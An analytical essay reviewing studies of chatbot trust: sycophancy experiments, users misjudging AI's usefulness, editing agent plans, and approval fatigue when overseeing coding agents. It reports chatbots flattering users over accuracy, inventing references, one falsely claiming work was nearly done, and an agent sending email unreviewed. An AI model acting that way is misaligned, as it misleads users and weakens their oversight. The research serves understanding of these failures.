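Two of the students described how their trust in ChatGPT had changed. Both had started out thinking it was reliable because it was helping them. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, checked its output, found it "accurate or close enough" and trusted it more. Ishaan, a postgraduate, had begun to trust it for gathering information, but then he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. Until he checked, he had as much reason as Tom to think ChatGPT was reliable.

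Suppose a paralegal needs 40 minutes to find a precedent by hand, and she checks any answer a chatbot gives her. A correct answer saves her 30 minutes, and a wrong answer that she spots adds 10.

| Share of answers that are right | Average time saved if she spots every error | Average time she thinks she saves if she spots none |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60% | 14 minutes | 30 minutes |
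| 25% | None | 30 minutes |

A user who spots every error will find a chatbot less useful as it becomes less reliable, so her impression of its usefulness is good evidence of its reliability. If she spots none, the chatbot will seem equally useful however unreliable it is. Her impression then fails the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues set for warranted trust, because it would not change if someone made the system worse.

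Even an accurate judgement of a system's usefulness is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time saves this paralegal 14 minutes per precedent, but only because she checks its answers. If months of savings persuade her to stop checking, four in ten of the precedents she files will be wrong.

### Why errors may not drive users away

Some people continue to use a chatbot after it has failed them badly. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. In the spring and early summer of 2025, they collected video diaries, visited participants at home or at work for interviews of about two hours, and spoke to 12 of them again later. They also interviewed a friend or relative alongside four of the participants in each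 country.

Participants most often reported that AI had increased their agency, by which the researchers mean the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Some felt they got more done or thought more clearly. Others felt better able to manage their emotions or deal with other people, and a smaller number said they could now find their way through institutions, such as support services for an autistic child. Agency in this sense is broader than control over the chatbot.

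These gains often outweighed errors when people decided whether to keep using AI. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly replied that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She did not consider giving up the chatbot. By her account, it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

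An American medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. Finding the error did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said.

Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional models of trust cannot explain such behaviour. In those models, people adopt a machine only once it is reasonably reliable, and withdraw trust when it fails. The researchers suggest that chatbot users instead judge how using AI makes them feel about themselves. That may explain why people keep using chatbots, but the distinction between trust and reliance already allows for such behaviour. A translator who expects mistakes on every page can still use a chatbot every day. Teddy, a salesman in the study, similarly reasoned that the risk is worth taking if an error is unlikely and would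 do little harm.

Teddy's reasoning only works if he can fairly estimate how likely an error is. Dagmar, a lawyer who used chatbots for translation, said that they present wrong results so believably that she found it hard to tell them from correct ones. The medical student said he had never trusted his chatbot, but he still carried on through a long conversation with a false figure in it, so he may have trusted it more than he thought.

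How much a chatbot seemed to help also depended on the user. Participants with unpredictable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, who was working several jobs after losing a parent, called her chatbot her "nutritionist" and "big sister" and credited it with reversing her prediabetes. Nathan, a teacher with a settled life and many friends, used AI mostly for administration and found it merely efficient. Reliability alone can't explain these differences, which probably depend more on what each person lacked when they started.

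Ethnography can show how people explain their own behaviour, but it can't establish what caused that behaviour. Beacock and colleagues chose keen early adopters who were all using a chatbot daily when the study began, so the sample left out people who had already given up on chatbots because of errors. The researchers did not test whether participants' abilities or circumstances had improved as much as participants felt, and they accept that some gains may be illusory. Google, which makes one of the chatbots that participants used, funded the work.

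### Agreement and approval

When users can't check an answer, they may judge it partly by whether it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. The researchers then ran two experiments on how users respond.

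In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the average ratings from people who got the sycophantic version, relative to those from people who got the other version.

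| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

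The differences in trust, quality and likelihood of reuse are modest, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 of a point on scales of about seven points. But they appeared after a single response or a short chat, and the sycophantic model got the higher ratings. Trust in performance combined ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the model was, and taking the user's side is not evidence of any of these qualities. Participants also described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as they did the other model.

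In the experiment on people's own conflicts, the non-sycophantic model was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although nobody had established who was at fault. This weakens the comparison, because some participants may simply have disliked being condemned, perhaps wrongly. The experiment with imagined disputes makes a fairer comparison, since its critical response followed the forum's verdict. The effects on trust and approval were about as large in that experiment.

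Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added a comparison with a model's ordinary behaviour. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no extra instructions and with three different personas. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits and stand by its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while remaining respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was told to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona was told to put agreement before accuracy. They tested all four versions on neutral questions, then on questions where a simulated user kept pressing for another answer.

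| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different tests, so only comparisons within a column are very informative. The instructions hardly affected how many neutral questions the model could answer, but they greatly affected how easily it gave way.

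Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the four personas about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective persona 0.52 lower than the default for trust, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.78 lower for respect. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly better than the default on any of these. Discussions with the objective persona left people less confident in their opinions 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the default. That may be healthy on questions where reasonable people disagree, but people might not enjoy it.

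These results do not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because accuracy and approval were measured in different tasks. The topics that people discussed had no agreed right answer, so participants could not notice that one persona was more accurate. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of the model's disagreement from that of its tone. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between personas. The objective persona's lower ratings therefore did not reflect worse help, at least on the emails, but its independence did not lead to better drafts either.

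The default model may already agree with users so often that agreeing more would not raise their approval. On three sets of questions where 50% would have been neutral, it sided with the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time. Together with the results of Cheng and colleagues, this suggests that users mark a model down for opposing them more than they reward it for extra flattery.

Ratings of real conversations suggest something similar. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. Severe forms of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

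The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a different reply. They may have liked something else about the conversation. But if they had noticed the risk and minded it, their ratings would probably have been lower.

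A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted or made judgements against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings partly reflect how harm was identified, since the signs often included regret, as when someone sent a message the chatbot had drafted and wrote back "it wasn't me". The high ratings are more informative, because people who had come to believe something false, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory, mostly went on believing it and so had no reason to mark the chatbot down.

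### Misjudging one's own gains

Users rarely know how well they would have done without a system, which makes it hard to judge how much it helped. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI had solved 9.5 problems on average. The participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 on average but thought they had solved 16.5.

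AI did not necessarily cause that overconfidence. In a second experiment, the researchers offered payment for accurate estimates and included a group without AI.

| Group | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four problems. Their estimates differed by 3.5 problems, almost exactly the real difference of 3.6. Individuals in the first experiment judged their own gain somewhat less accurately. They guessed they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, which implies a gain of 4.9, while the comparison with the earlier study suggests about 3.5.

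They overestimated ChatGPT's own score by more. Before the test, they guessed that it would solve about 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own. Afterward, they raised that estimate to nearly 18, but it actually averaged 13.65. Working through the problems with the chatbot had made their estimate worse, probably because they got no feedback on which answers were wrong. They were also almost as confident in incorrect answers, averaging 77 out of 100, as in correct ones, averaging 82.

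People who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. According to Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and often just copied the question in and accepted the answer.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took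 19% longer with AI.

That slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR's later results differ. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because some developers declined to take part rather than do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

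In the first trial, skilled people doing familiar work got the direction of the effect wrong, even after finishing the tasks themselves. People do not always overestimate the benefit, though. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes another coding experiment in which participants estimated a gain of about 35% and had actually gained more. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a company trial in which developers were about 21% faster with AI, so the tools of that period did help in some settings. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of AI coding assistants, found that results based on perception were more positive than those based on objective measures.

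People can also overrate a system by treating time saved as value gained. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but median answers to three questions about how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than before, but might never have bothered to build one without AI. METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group.

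Getting help with an assignment can leave students learning less. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' performance in mathematics by 48%, but those students later did 17% worse in exams than students who had not used it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that features which earn AI tutors high ratings may undermine learning, because immediate answers remove the effort that learning requires. A student's high rating may accurately reflect how much the tutor helped with homework without showing how much the student learned.

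### What happens when developers train on ratings

Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to evaluate them. In a common method, people compare or rate responses, and developers use these judgements to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people will like. They then adjust the chatbot so that the preference model scores its responses higher. This makes the chatbot more accurate if people like accurate answers, but it can also make the chatbot more likely to agree with users if people like agreement, whether or not anyone intends it.

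Whether training favours flattery or truthfulness depends a good deal on whether users discover errors before they rate. Imagine 100 users answering a factual question, 30 of them wrongly. A truthful model agrees with 70 and corrects 30, while a flattering model agrees with all 100. Suppose 80% of users approve of a reply that agrees with them and 60% approve of one that corrects them. The truthful model gets 74 approvals and the flattering one gets 80, so training favours flattery. Now suppose some of the 30 misled users find out the truth before they rate, and only 20% of those still approve. If more than 10 find out, the truthful model gets more approvals than the flattering one.

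Training on ratings can therefore widen the gap between perceived helpfulness and reliability where users find answers hardest to check. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, because it makes people more willing to come back.

It is less clear how far this has happened in practice. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude generate up to 32 responses to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from larger sets of responses made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Raw thumbs-up ratings would have suggested an increase, so this preference model seems to have offset some of that pressure without reducing the problem.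 The prompts were not typical of real use, and the AI grader that classified the replies was inconsistent.

Developers also train on other material, including examples based on written principles, so user ratings are only one influence on a model. If extra flattery does not raise approval further, as Naveed and Fain found, training on ratings should stop encouraging it at some point. This is only partly reassuring, because the default model in their study was already much less accurate under pressure than the objective persona.

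### Whether satisfaction is itself a benefit

A satisfied user has arguably received something of value, even if the answer was inaccurate. Sheilagh, a musician in the study by Beacock and colleagues, said that AI reassured her and reminded her of her good qualities. If that keeps her writing songs, it has helped her. The developers who turned down METR's trial may have wanted to keep a similar benefit. Another developer, who did take part, compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A less tiring day is a real benefit even if the work takes just as long. Sharma and colleagues allow that users may rate disempowering conversations highly because of a robust human desire to defer, and they do not regard deference as harmful in itself.

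The reply is right that developers should not treat satisfaction as worthless. But finding a system helpful is still not evidence that it is reliable, because reassurance feels the same whether or not the facts behind it are true. The system's answers can also affect people other than the user. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the people who felt better about a quarrel were less willing to apologise or make amends, and the other party had no say in the chatbot's ratings.

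Satisfaction also counts for less when it depends on a mistake about what one is getting. Participants who called the sycophantic model objective thought they had received an outside opinion. Naveed and Fain gave their default model 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side, and in about a quarter of them it told both parties that they were not at fault. Someone who learns that the chatbot would have sided with their opponent too has probably lost most of what they valued in its verdict, whereas a developer who learns that AI has not made her faster may still prefer to work with it because it makes her day easier.

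## Felt control: steering, correcting and approving

Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can request a warmer tone, rewrite the second paragraph or throw the draft away. An agent working on someone's computer may ask for approval before it deletes a file. These features give people power over what a system does and usually make them feel in control. But people can feel in control without having much power over the system, and the power they have helps little if they can't tell when to use it.

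| Case | Feels in control | Can change the result | Can see when it needs changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor corrects a chatbot's draft on her own subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A beginner approves a command he can't read | Yes | Yes | No |
| An accountant reads about a mistaken payment her agent has already made | No | No | Yes |
| A user moves a slider that is connected to nothing | Yes | No | No |

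Only the editor is likely to reduce the number of errors. The beginner could stop a harmful command but would have to guess which commands were harmful.

Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, surveyed 60 papers on tools that give users some control over language models. In co-writing tools, it was often unclear how much initiative users kept, and few studies examined whether users could override the model's underlying assumptions. Many tools let people adjust only surface features, such as tone. Belosevic also warns that asking people to configure or judge a model before they understand how it behaves may lead them to trust it too much.

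### A slider that does nothing

Suppose a developer adds a slider marked "caution" to a chatbot but doesn't connect it to anything. Users who move it feel that they have set the chatbot up to suit them, so when they disagree with it, they accept its answer 80% of the time instead of 50%. They are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The table shows how many answers they get right over 100 yes-or-no questions on which they and the chatbot disagree.

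| Chatbot is right on | Score without the slider | Score with the slider |
|---|---|---|
| 70 questions | 50 | 62 |
| 50 questions | 50 | 50 |
| 30 questions | 50 | 38 |

The slider helps users whose chatbot is usually right when they disagree with it, and harms those whose chatbot is usually wrong. In signal detection terms, it changes their bias but leaves their sensitivity at zero. The extra trust also fails the causal test for warranted trust, because the slider would have had the same effect if someone had made the model worse.

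The slider trick may do harm even when the chatbot is more accurate than its users overall. The same chatbot may be better than a user on common facts and worse on obscure citations, so the slider would raise that user's score on the first and lower it on the second. A user who believed the slider worked would also have less reason to look for this difference.

### Algorithm aversion and adjustable forecasts

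People respond even to controls that do little more than the slider. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), while looking for a remedy to a problem they had described in 2015. Simple statistical models forecast many things better than people do, including exam results and whether prisoners will reoffend, but people often prefer human judgement. In the 2015 experiments, participants chose between using only an algorithm's forecasts and using only their own. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had watched it forecast, and so had seen its mistakes, were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

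These participants were less tolerant of the algorithm's mistakes than of people's larger ones, although it is reasonable to trust a system somewhat less after it makes a mistake. An earlier version of the 2018 paper describes beliefs that may help explain this. People tended to think algorithms weigh information more consistently, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to a rule. Someone who believes this might accept a forecast more readily if they could overrule it in an unusual case.

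To test that idea, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more money for more accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model based on data from thousands of students, and they knew its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly varied how much control participants had over the model's forecasts.

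| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, they had to accept its forecasts | 32% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts | 73% |

A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not alter it, compared with 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. With the smallest limit, always adjusting in the right direction could reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles only to 15.5, and people who chose the model moved its forecasts by just 1.33 percentiles on average.

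Control also affected what people thought of the model. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method. The model was the same for everyone, but those who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and later rated the model as more accurate relative to themselves. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. Part of the difference may be because people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, and so never learned how inaccurate they were.

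People who could adjust the model made better forecasts in the first two experiments because more of them used it. Their adjustments did little to improve its forecasts. In the second round of the third experiment, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on themselves, 18.2 for those who used the model unaltered, 17.9 for those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely. People had chosen these methods themselves, which makes the groups harder to compare. In the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, people who adjusted freely did significantly worse than those who had to accept the model's forecasts.

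The same effect would increase error if the model were less accurate than people working alone. If people are off by an average of 24.5 percentiles alone and 18.2 with the model, raising the share who use it from 32% to 76% cuts the average error from about 22.5 to 19.7. If the model were off by 30, the same rise in use would increase the average error from about 26.3 to 28.7. Fewer people might have chosen such a model, since the researchers told everyone its average error in advance, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people may refuse a model that is much less accurate. Chatbot users are rarely told the error rate for their task.

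The researchers repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. In another experiment, with about 2,000 people, they compared the model with a previous participant who was not an expert. Being able to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the previous participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. A little control therefore seems to appeal to people even when the forecasts come from a person. The original team ran all these replications, using laboratory volunteers and online workers. Testing professional forecasters would be more informative, because they may know things a model does not, so letting them make large changes could improve accuracy.

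### Steering a chatbot

Chatbot users can do much more than make limited adjustments. They can tell the chatbot what to do, give it background and ask it to try again. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who often used chatbots for emotional support. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared some of their chat transcripts and then gave interviews. Seventeen described learning to shape the chatbot's responses as part of how they came to trust it. One said, "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond." Twenty-one described being in control of the conversation, often because they judged for themselves how good the answers were.

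Their control was partly real, since someone who explains a family quarrel in more detail may well get more relevant advice. But a chatbot that responds the way a user wants may be easier to trust without being any more accurate. Naveed and Fain found that agreeable models give in to pressure more easily, so a user who steers a chatbot towards reassurance can even make it less reliable while feeling more in control of it. Users can also ask for disagreement, and some of Volpato's participants said it was up to them to do so, but this requires them to suspect that they might be wrong.

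Many participants also thought that users are mainly responsible if a conversation turns out badly, because users control it. Most took the interview question to be about an unspecified user, not their own mistakes, and Volpato and colleagues note that they might answer differently about harm to themselves.

If people do think this way about their own conversations, a chatbot's errors could have less effect on their trust in it. A user who blames a false answer on bad wording will try to reword the question and may go on trusting the chatbot as before. This would be nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion, in which people judge a machine too harshly for its mistakes. Sometimes the user would be right, since vague questions do produce poor answers. But if the question is clear and the chatbot cites a book that doesn't exist, the user isn't to blame, except perhaps for not checking the reference.

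### Correcting an agent's plan

An agent that makes a plan and then carries it out gives users two chances to correct it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise the actions, do both or do neither. Those who supervised could approve each action, give feedback or specify a different action. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

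Most participants used the control they had. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could supervise actions, 114 stepped in at least once. The table shows how often each task ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Could edit plan | Could supervise actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
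| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Most of the differences are too small to be statistically reliable, but three are informative. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people managed to do it. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and editing it made the results worse. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervising the agent's actions gave people a chance to catch this.

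Being able to change the plan therefore helped when it contained a mistake that people could spot and repair. But across all three tasks with correct plans, editing lowered the plan's quality.

Being able to edit the plans did not help people judge them, either. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result, and counted trust as calibrated if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group. Since half of the original plans were flawed, anyone who trusted them all would have got the same score. The groups that could not edit came very close to doing that, with about 87% of participants on average trusting the plan whether it was flawed or correct. Supervising the actions did not significantly improve people's judgement of the results, which was right about 65% of the time whether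 or not they could step in.

He et al. had expected editing to make people more critical, much as debugging makes a programmer look for faults. It didn't, perhaps partly because a plausible plan gives little sign of where the faults are. Users' involvement also made the work more demanding, and editing plans made it more frustrating.

Control did not raise people's general trust in the agent either, unlike in the forecasting experiments. Repairing a plan takes more effort than adjusting a forecast, and it may also draw attention to the agent's limitations. Either could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't separate them.

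Newer agents are far more capable than one built on GPT-3.5. They probably produce more correct plans, so users would have more chances to introduce errors through careless editing. The remaining mistakes could also be harder for users to spot.

### Confirming an action

Confirming an action is less work for the user than correcting one. In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) had working adults submit a business travel request through a German-language chatbot. One version acted as soon as it had enough information, and the other asked the user to confirm first. The analysis covers 462 people, although the abstract gives the number as 451.

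Confirmation had no significant effect on ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use or usefulness when the researchers examined each separately. The autonomy questions included whether people felt they "could control how the tasks were done", so confirmation did not noticeably increase felt control. Hennekeuser and colleagues found a small effect on the five ratings taken together, but it only just reached statistical significance, and its meaning for users is unclear. The trip was imaginary, so an unwanted request would have had no real consequences for participants.

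People care about confirmation much more when an action affects someone else. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had all used chatbots but had little experience with agents. They asked it to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5.

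| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Sending the email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning the schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking the submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student, and all 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, in which a user accepts that the agent did competent work but wishes it had not acted without permission.

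The researchers labelled checking the submission, not sending the email, as the task with the highest stakes, because handing in the wrong file could affect a grade. But the agent only identified a file for that task, and the student could check it before acting. The researchers suggest that people want to approve actions that they can't undo and that other people will see. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to establish this. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the loss of trust may reflect worse work.

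Pochampally and colleagues describe the students' trust as "calibrated per task". Trust varied between tasks, but the study did not compare it with how often the agent made mistakes on each task, so it can't show whether the differences were justified. The wish to approve the email is easier to defend, because reading a short email takes less than a minute and an embarrassing one can't be taken back. A student could sensibly insist on seeing it first even if the agent was usually right.

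In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) also found that the kind of task mattered more than what people had been told about AI. They had 280 people in Italy read about the history of AI, its technical abilities or how to make tiramisu, then rate imaginary AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Neither text about AI raised trust significantly above that of the tiramisu group. People trusted the systems most for insurance and least for relationships. Except in medicine, they also trusted systems that made recommendations more than ones that generated content. This may be partly because recommendations leave the final decision with the user, but the study did not measure felt control.

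### Approving a coding agent's work

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, show how people use their control across many sessions. The agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked for permission before such actions unless the user changed the settings to let it proceed without asking. Users could also interrupt it at any time.

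Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every action in advance have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent work can watch what it does and step in when something looks wrong. On this view, experienced users give up approving each action, which takes a lot of attention, but keep the ability to intervene where it matters.

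The figures are also consistent with users becoming complacent. The news site The Decoder stressed that experienced users grant the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. They let at least nine in ten turns run without interruption, and one turn can include many actions. An interruption may come too late to prevent harm. It can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but it can't recall a sent message or restore a deleted file that has no backup.

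The rates alone don't show whether users who rarely interrupt are careless or have an agent that rarely goes wrong. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users stopped in time and how many they missed. Experienced users may also give the agent different work from beginners, and people who found it untrustworthy may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

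In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if only 7% deserved refusal.

A later experiment, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in August 2026, tested attention more directly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers complete coding tasks. Partway through, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command, though approving it did no real damage. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after more than 50 requests.

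The testers could have prevented the harm by refusing, but most of them apparently either did not notice the danger or did not take it seriously. They might have been more careful with their own files than they were in a test environment. Still, the drop over long sessions suggests that repeatedly approving actions reduces the attention that makes approval useful. A user who stops approving every action may therefore lose less protection than it seems, because so few people catch the dangerous ones.

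People seem to use their control more when they can understand what they are approving. According to 华尔街见闻, users by then approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A programmer can compare a plan with what they wanted, while a single command may mean little without its context. Some of the rejections were probably requests for a different approach rather than discoveries of an error, and He's experiment shows that people can also trust flawed plans. But approving a plan at least directs the user's attention to a decision they may have an opinion about.

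Anthropic used the results on approvals to justify asking for fewer of them, so it had an interest in the outcome. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had set another default. In this mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves, but many may have kept the default, so sessions that run without approvals are no longer good evidence of how much users trust the agent.

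## Comfort: ease, warmth and fluent conversation

People use the word "comfort" for at least three feelings about a chatbot. *Reading ease* is how little effort it takes to follow what the chatbot writes. *Social ease* is the feeling of dealing with someone friendly, familiar and unlikely to judge. *Peace of mind* is the absence of worry about leaving a task to the chatbot. A user can have one of these without the others. For example, a shopkeeper may find a chatbot clear and pleasant but still worry about the tax return it prepared for her.

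Suppose two chatbots give clearly written answers to questions about which medicines are safe to take together. One is curt and is right 95% of the time. The other asks how the user is feeling and wishes them well, but is right only 70% of the time.

| | Curt chatbot, 95% right | Warm chatbot, 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ease | High | High |
| Social ease | Low | High |
| Peace of mind, before the user learns any results | Probably lower | Probably higher |
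| Peace of mind, after the user has learned many results | High | Low |

The two chatbots are equally easy to read, and the worse one is socially easier to talk to. Only peace of mind can come to reflect how reliable a chatbot is, and only if the user gets feedback on its answers. Users may get very little feedback on answers about medicines, because a bad combination often does no harm that anyone notices.

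Social ease can still improve an answer indirectly. Someone who doesn't fear being judged may tell a chatbot that they drink alcohol every evening, which matters for many medicines. But they would feel just as comfortable with a chatbot that ignored this information.

### Fluent text

*Processing fluency* is psychologists' term for the ease with which people take in information. People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true when it is easy to process, for example because they have seen it before or because the print is clear. Clear writing can be a reasonable clue that a human writer is right, since people who understand a subject can often explain it well. It is a much poorer clue with language models, which write clearly even when they are wrong.

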